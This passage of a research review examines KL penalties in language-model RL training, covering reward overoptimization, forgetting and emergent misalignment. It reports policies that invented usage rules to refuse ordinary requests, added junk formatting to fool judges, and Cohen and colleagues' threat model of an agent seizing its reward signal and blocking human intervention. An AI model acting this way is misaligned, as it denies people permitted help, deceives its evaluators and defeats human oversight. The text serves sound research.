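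In the chat experiment, a small reward model provided the proxy reward and a much larger one represented people's true preferences. The reference policy scored 16.37, the KL-penalized policy 16.81 and the unpenalized policy 9.16. But the benefit depended on the penalty's coefficient. At about a third of the best value, the median score was 12.73, well below the reference policy's. Even at the best value, the policy from one of the five runs hacked the reward, and its responses beat the reference policy's in only 12% of comparisons.

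The two divergences may no longer be equivalent once a model runs commands. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the model doesn't interact with its environment within a turn. When the turn ends, a command may run, and its result depends on files, servers and other people, so it can vary from one run to the next. Two different commands can also leave a disk in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expect the two divergences to differ as developers train agents over many turns or with tools.

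An occupancy penalty would help such an agent only if it covered the right states. If the state is only the agent's transcript, including tool outputs, the two KL divergences are still equal, because the probabilities of each tool output are the same under both policies and cancel. The penalty would count the loss of a folder only if the comparison included the contents of the disk, and somebody would have to decide which contents matter.

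Even with the right states, occupancy penalties depend on how unusual a state is under the reference policy, whereas attainable utility preservation depends on what the agent could still achieve from that state. Smashing a vase and moving it to an odd shelf get the same occupancy penalty if the resulting states are equally rare, even though only the move can be undone.

Occupancy penalties can also bring back offsetting, because they continue as long as the state remains unusual. In the conveyor-belt example, if the vase usually breaks under the reference policy, an agent that has rescued it can reduce its penalty by putting it back on the belt.

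### An imitator as the safe default

The discussion so far has assumed that the reference policy is acceptable. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2025) questions this assumption for reference policies that only predict what a trusted person would do. They wrote that all leading language models were KL-regularized to such a predictor. Later changes in training practice have made that claim outdated, but the argument applies wherever developers still use such a predictor as the reference.

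KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy close to a model that imitates a person can be far from the person. Suppose the person never disables a backup, but the imitator does so with probability 1%. The imitator is still an excellent predictor, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. A policy that disables the backup every time is 4.6 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the person.

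An imitator cannot set these probabilities to zero, because in a new situation it has too little information to rule the behavior out. Cohen and colleagues formalize this with an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which gives a prior weight to every computable hypothesis about how the person acts. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so simpler hypotheses count for more.

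Any hypothesis about the person can be extended with an instruction to pursue a near-maximal reward once event E happens. The new program is longer by Δ bits, enough to describe E, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, plus a fixed amount of code for planning. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the original. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so past data can't favor either one. When E first happens, the imitator must therefore give a weight of at least 2^−Δ to pursuing the reward. A policy that pursues the reward from then on has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

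If the extra instruction takes 100 bits, for example, the total is at most 69 nats, which averages less than 0.007 nats per action over 10,000 later actions. The policy can also imitate the person until E happens, which saves its whole budget for afterwards.

More demonstrations hardly help. As they cover more simple events, the simplest event not yet covered takes longer to describe, but the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The danger also depends on the reward being flawed enough for near-maximal reward to be a bad outcome. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that takes control of its own reward signal and stops people from intervening.

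### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of this argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The original model played a student and served as the reference policy for the teacher, which was trained by reinforcement learning. The teacher earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune, so the researchers limited the policy to a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

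With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its 20 nats in the first few turns. After that, the reference policy predicted more silence, so each further empty turn used few more. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it was silent only part of the time.

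With GPT-3.5-turbo as judge, the untrained teacher beat the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. The researchers then doubled the conversation length without raising the KL budget, which halved the divergence per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. The researchers conclude that developers should monitor total divergence instead of divergence per token.

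They also doubt that the teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 (about e^10) of the relevant conversations in Mixtral's training data. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from the people who wrote the data than from the model that imitates them. But they are guessing, because they did not examine the data, and internet text does contain long runs of repeated or empty lines.

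The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. In the theory, behavior is simple because near-optimal policies have short descriptions, but silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that both the reference model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly. Solomonoff induction is also far from how anyone trains a language model. They did observe that a policy can enter a simple pattern with a modest KL divergence from the reference policy, and then stay there with little further divergence.

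### Asking for help instead of guessing

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, which holds with high probability at suitable settings, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, and it cannot do anything the person would never do.

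Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. In the idealized version, requests for help become rare over time. The method would also limit abilities far beyond the person's, since the policy has to stay near what a person might do.

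Impact measures have a similar problem with their baselines. An inaction baseline requires predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing, and an imitative reference requires predicting what a person would do. Both predictions are least reliable in new situations. The imitator does better on the winding road because a person would keep steering. The pessimistic imitator loses some of this advantage because a car that stops steering to ask for help may crash before anyone answers.

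## What experiments and current training practice show

Researchers have tested the KL penalty on language models as a way to prevent reward hacking and as a way to prevent unwanted changes in the model's other behavior, such as getting worse at reading comprehension while learning to follow instructions. These changes are side effects of training, whereas impact measures deal with side effects of acting in the world. A model that keeps all its earlier behavior can still delete the wrong folder if it already tended to delete folders.

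### The penalty as early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured reward hacking without paying for human judgments at every step. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models on these labels and optimized GPT-3 policies against them. The gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the reinforcement learning runs roughly followed

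gold score = d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs, and b was smaller for larger reward models. The curve peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and is back at zero, the starting policy's score, at ln d = a/b. The divergence there is e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak, so a policy that drifts that far has lost everything it gained. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a reward model.

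Those runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's divergence from the starting model. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence would have given the same score. The penalized policies had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers warned that the finding might depend on their training settings.

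If the finding held in general, the penalty would control how far a policy moves but not whether it moves in a good direction, much as Moya and colleagues argue in theory. The penalty could still be useful, but choosing β would require the same knowledge as choosing when to stop training.

The experiments also show that a nat of divergence doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of optimization. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. Gao and colleagues add that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget.

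### Later tests against reward hacking

Later experiments differ on how much the penalty helps. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) report the clearest success in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger model judged its summaries against human-written ones. The supervised model won 25.6% of comparisons. Training with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty raised the win rate to 40.2%, at a KL divergence of 9.2. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 7.2%, at a divergence of 192.6.

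They then made the reward model pessimistic. They repeatedly sampled 64 summaries, picked the one the reward model scored highest, and trained the reward model to score such winners lower relative to ordinary summaries while still fitting the human preference data. This removes many of the inflated scores that a policy could exploit. With the pessimistic reward model, the policy won 40.8% of comparisons without a KL penalty and 36.0% with one, even though the unpenalized policy's divergence from its reference was 114. In this task, a policy can therefore be very far from its reference and still write good summaries, provided the reward model is reliable where the policy ends up.

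Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a KL penalty did not prevent a policy from hacking its judge. They used a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. To test the KL penalty, they trained Llama-3.1-8B against their largest non-reasoning judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked the judge in a similar way at every weight.

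In runs without a KL penalty, one policy trained with a reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that banned them, and praise its own refusal. The gold-standard model gave these responses high scores. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5. The reference model would almost never write such responses, so a strong KL penalty might have prevented them, but the researchers tested the penalty only with the non-reasoning judge.

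*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which has no reference policy. Gradient regularization penalizes the squared length of the reward's gradient, which steers training toward policies whose reward changes little when the model's parameters change slightly. The idea is that hacks are often narrow peaks in the reward, such as odd formatting that fools a judge.

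In their general instruction-following task, compared with an unregularized run, the KL penalty raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest. Gradient regularization did better, at 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. The researchers stopped every run early, including the unregularized ones, based on its win rate during training, so early stopping alone does not easily explain the penalty's gain.

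They also trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checked the final answer and its format, and the other was a score from a small language model that could see the correct answer. The table gives the accuracy on test problems.

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
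| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the judge scored answers, models trained without regularization learned to add extra brackets and new HTML tags, which earned high scores for wrong answers. The KL penalty kept the larger model from collapsing. When the rule scored answers, the models had much less to exploit, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points.

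### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the teams made different comparisons, and both can be true of the same training run. Xu and colleagues compared the penalized policy with one that had drifted twenty times as far, which makes the penalty look essential. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence, which removes the benefit of stopping sooner.

The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. The judge experiments used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average score and divides by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is one point and the penalty's weight is 0.1, each nat of drift cancels roughly a tenth of a point of score, so a hack that raises the score from 5 to 9 outweighs the penalty on up to 40 nats. If the standard deviation falls to half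 a point, each nat cancels half as much. Even the largest weight in the sweep may therefore have been too weak to matter. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this division and searched for the best coefficient in their instruction-following task. Tuning also mattered in the chat experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, where too small a coefficient left the policy worse than its reference.

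In a further experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize, replacing the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. No fixed β matched the resets, which suggests that they do more than weaken the penalty, as a smaller β would. A one-billion-parameter model won 62.2% of comparisons when trained with a fixed reference and 78.1% when trained with resets, though one of the four models tested gained nothing. They also found that late in each round, after the reward had leveled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own summaries.

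Resetting the reference policy removes the penalty for earlier drift, which an impact regularizer should not do. Resets usually improved the summaries, which supports the view that the penalty is an aid to optimization. This result is weaker evidence about harm, because there are few ways a summary could do damage that a judge of summaries would miss.

### Forgetting other abilities

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests, including the reading comprehension sets SQuADv2 and DROP. Raising the KL coefficient lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on these two tests. Mixing pretraining data into the updates restored them with little loss of reward. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the trained policy with the reference policy only on prompts in the training set, so the model's answers to very different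 prompts can change while the measured divergence stays small. Pretraining data covers many more kinds of text.

A model's KL divergence from the original model on the training task can predict how much it forgets elsewhere. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on math, science questions and tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened old ones, while reinforcement learning improved it with little forgetting, even without a KL penalty.

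To find out why, the researchers trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. KL divergence on the digit task explained nearly all the variation in forgetting, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). Changes in the network's weights or internal activations predicted forgetting much less well. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the set of correct labels closest to the original network's predictions. In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting less closely, with an R² of 0.71.

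These figures are for KL(π_ref‖π), whereas the RLHF penalty uses KL(π‖π_ref). KL(π_ref‖π) is large when the trained model stops producing outputs the reference often produced, so we would expect it to track forgetting. But KL(π‖π_ref) tracked forgetting nearly as well in the toy task, with an R² of 0.93.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of the model's own samples. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time, the closest policy that always succeeds is the one that discards the failures and keeps the successes in their original proportions. Its divergence from the original is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92 nats. The researchers prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest successful policy available to the model. Supervised fine-tuning can move the model much further. For example,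 imitating a style of answer that the original model would produce one time in a million requires a divergence of at least 13.8 nats.

RL may cause so little forgetting that a KL penalty has little to prevent. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) tested this by using GRPO to train Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic game, with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). It measured forgetting on the tasks a model was not trained on, and on math and safety tests. The penalty made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned instruction following. The training method mattered far more. When the larger Llama model learned the arithmetic game, supervised fine-tuning lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4 points, while GRPO did not lower it.

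Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. According to both papers, training on a model's own samples protects its other abilities, but neither establishes whether small divergence is the reason.

### Emergent misalignment

A more alarming side effect of training is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start recommending self-harm in reply to everyday questions. A KL penalty toward the reference policy is a natural safeguard, since that policy already behaves acceptably on those questions.

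Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. Most of their training was supervised, so the harmful behavior came from the examples rather than a flawed reward. During training, a KL penalty compared the model with its original version on the fine-tuning data. They then asked the model general questions and had another model rate the replies.

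| Training data | Misaligned replies to general questions, no penalty | With KL penalty | Misaligned replies in the trained domain, no penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The KL penalty cut misalignment on general questions by at least 90% in every case, but it also kept the model from fully learning the narrow task. That is desirable when the task is giving bad legal advice, but the penalty also hinders learning harmless tasks. To show this, Kaczér and colleagues invented algebra problems in which the arithmetic symbols swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, while the penalized model never got above 1%. On problems with the usual meanings, the penalized model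 did better than the ordinarily fine-tuned one.

The penalty hindered learning more on some unfamiliar tasks than on others. On a reading test in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model scored 0%, the penalized model 44.6%, and the ordinarily fine-tuned model 41.6%. This may be because the Faroese answers appear in the passage and the model only has to copy them, whereas the swapped-symbol task requires answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. In a small reinforcement learning test on GSM8K, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%.

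As with InstructGPT, adding data worked better than adding a penalty. Kaczér and colleagues scored ordinary instruction-following examples by how much more probable they were under an aligned model than under misaligned ones. They removed refusals and mixed the highest-scoring examples into the training data, at 5% of its size. This cut general misalignment by 94% on average and did not stop the model from learning the narrow tasks or the swapped symbols, though its replies were less coherent than with the penalty.

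A developer can also compute the penalty on a separate set of ordinary prompts, so that it doesn't directly penalize changes in the model's behavior on the task. In informal experiments from 2025, this method limited misalignment better than mixing the same examples into the training data, but there was still a trade-off between limiting misalignment and learning the task. Preliminary work from 2026 suggests that a KL penalty may also make a model's written reasoning less revealing.

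### Training practice in 2025 and 2026

Whether developers use a KL penalty now depends largely on the kind of reward. Lambert's observation that most implementations keep it concerns RLHF, where the reward is a learned model. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent projects using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards have generally dropped it. They cite the 2025 models GLM-4.5 and Olmo, and explain that removing the penalty lets a model move further from its starting point. The developers of Kimi kept the penalty in 2025 to make training more stable. Some researchers also omit it with learned judges. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because it hadn't improved results.

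The math results above support the distinction, since the penalty helped when the reward came from a judge that the model could fool, but lowered accuracy or had no effect when it came from a rule. But training on a rule-based reward can still go wrong. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder math problems without regularization, its accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest problems kept rising slightly. The researchers call this a form of reward hacking, although the model earned reward only for correct answers.

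Without the penalty, clipping still restrains the policy. PPO and GRPO compute the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the recent policy that generated the sample. Once this ratio leaves a fixed range in the direction the reward favors, the token stops contributing to the update. Liu and colleagues used a range of 0.8 to 1.3 when they trained their judges.

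Clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total, because the comparison policy is updated during training. If a token's probability grew by a factor of 1.3 each time the comparison policy was replaced, about 50 replacements would take it from one in a million to one in two. A policy from a few moments ago is an even less useful baseline for measuring impact than a reference that resets every few hundred steps. Yet Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's built-in constraint greatly slowed the drift from the starting model and seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, though they did not know why.
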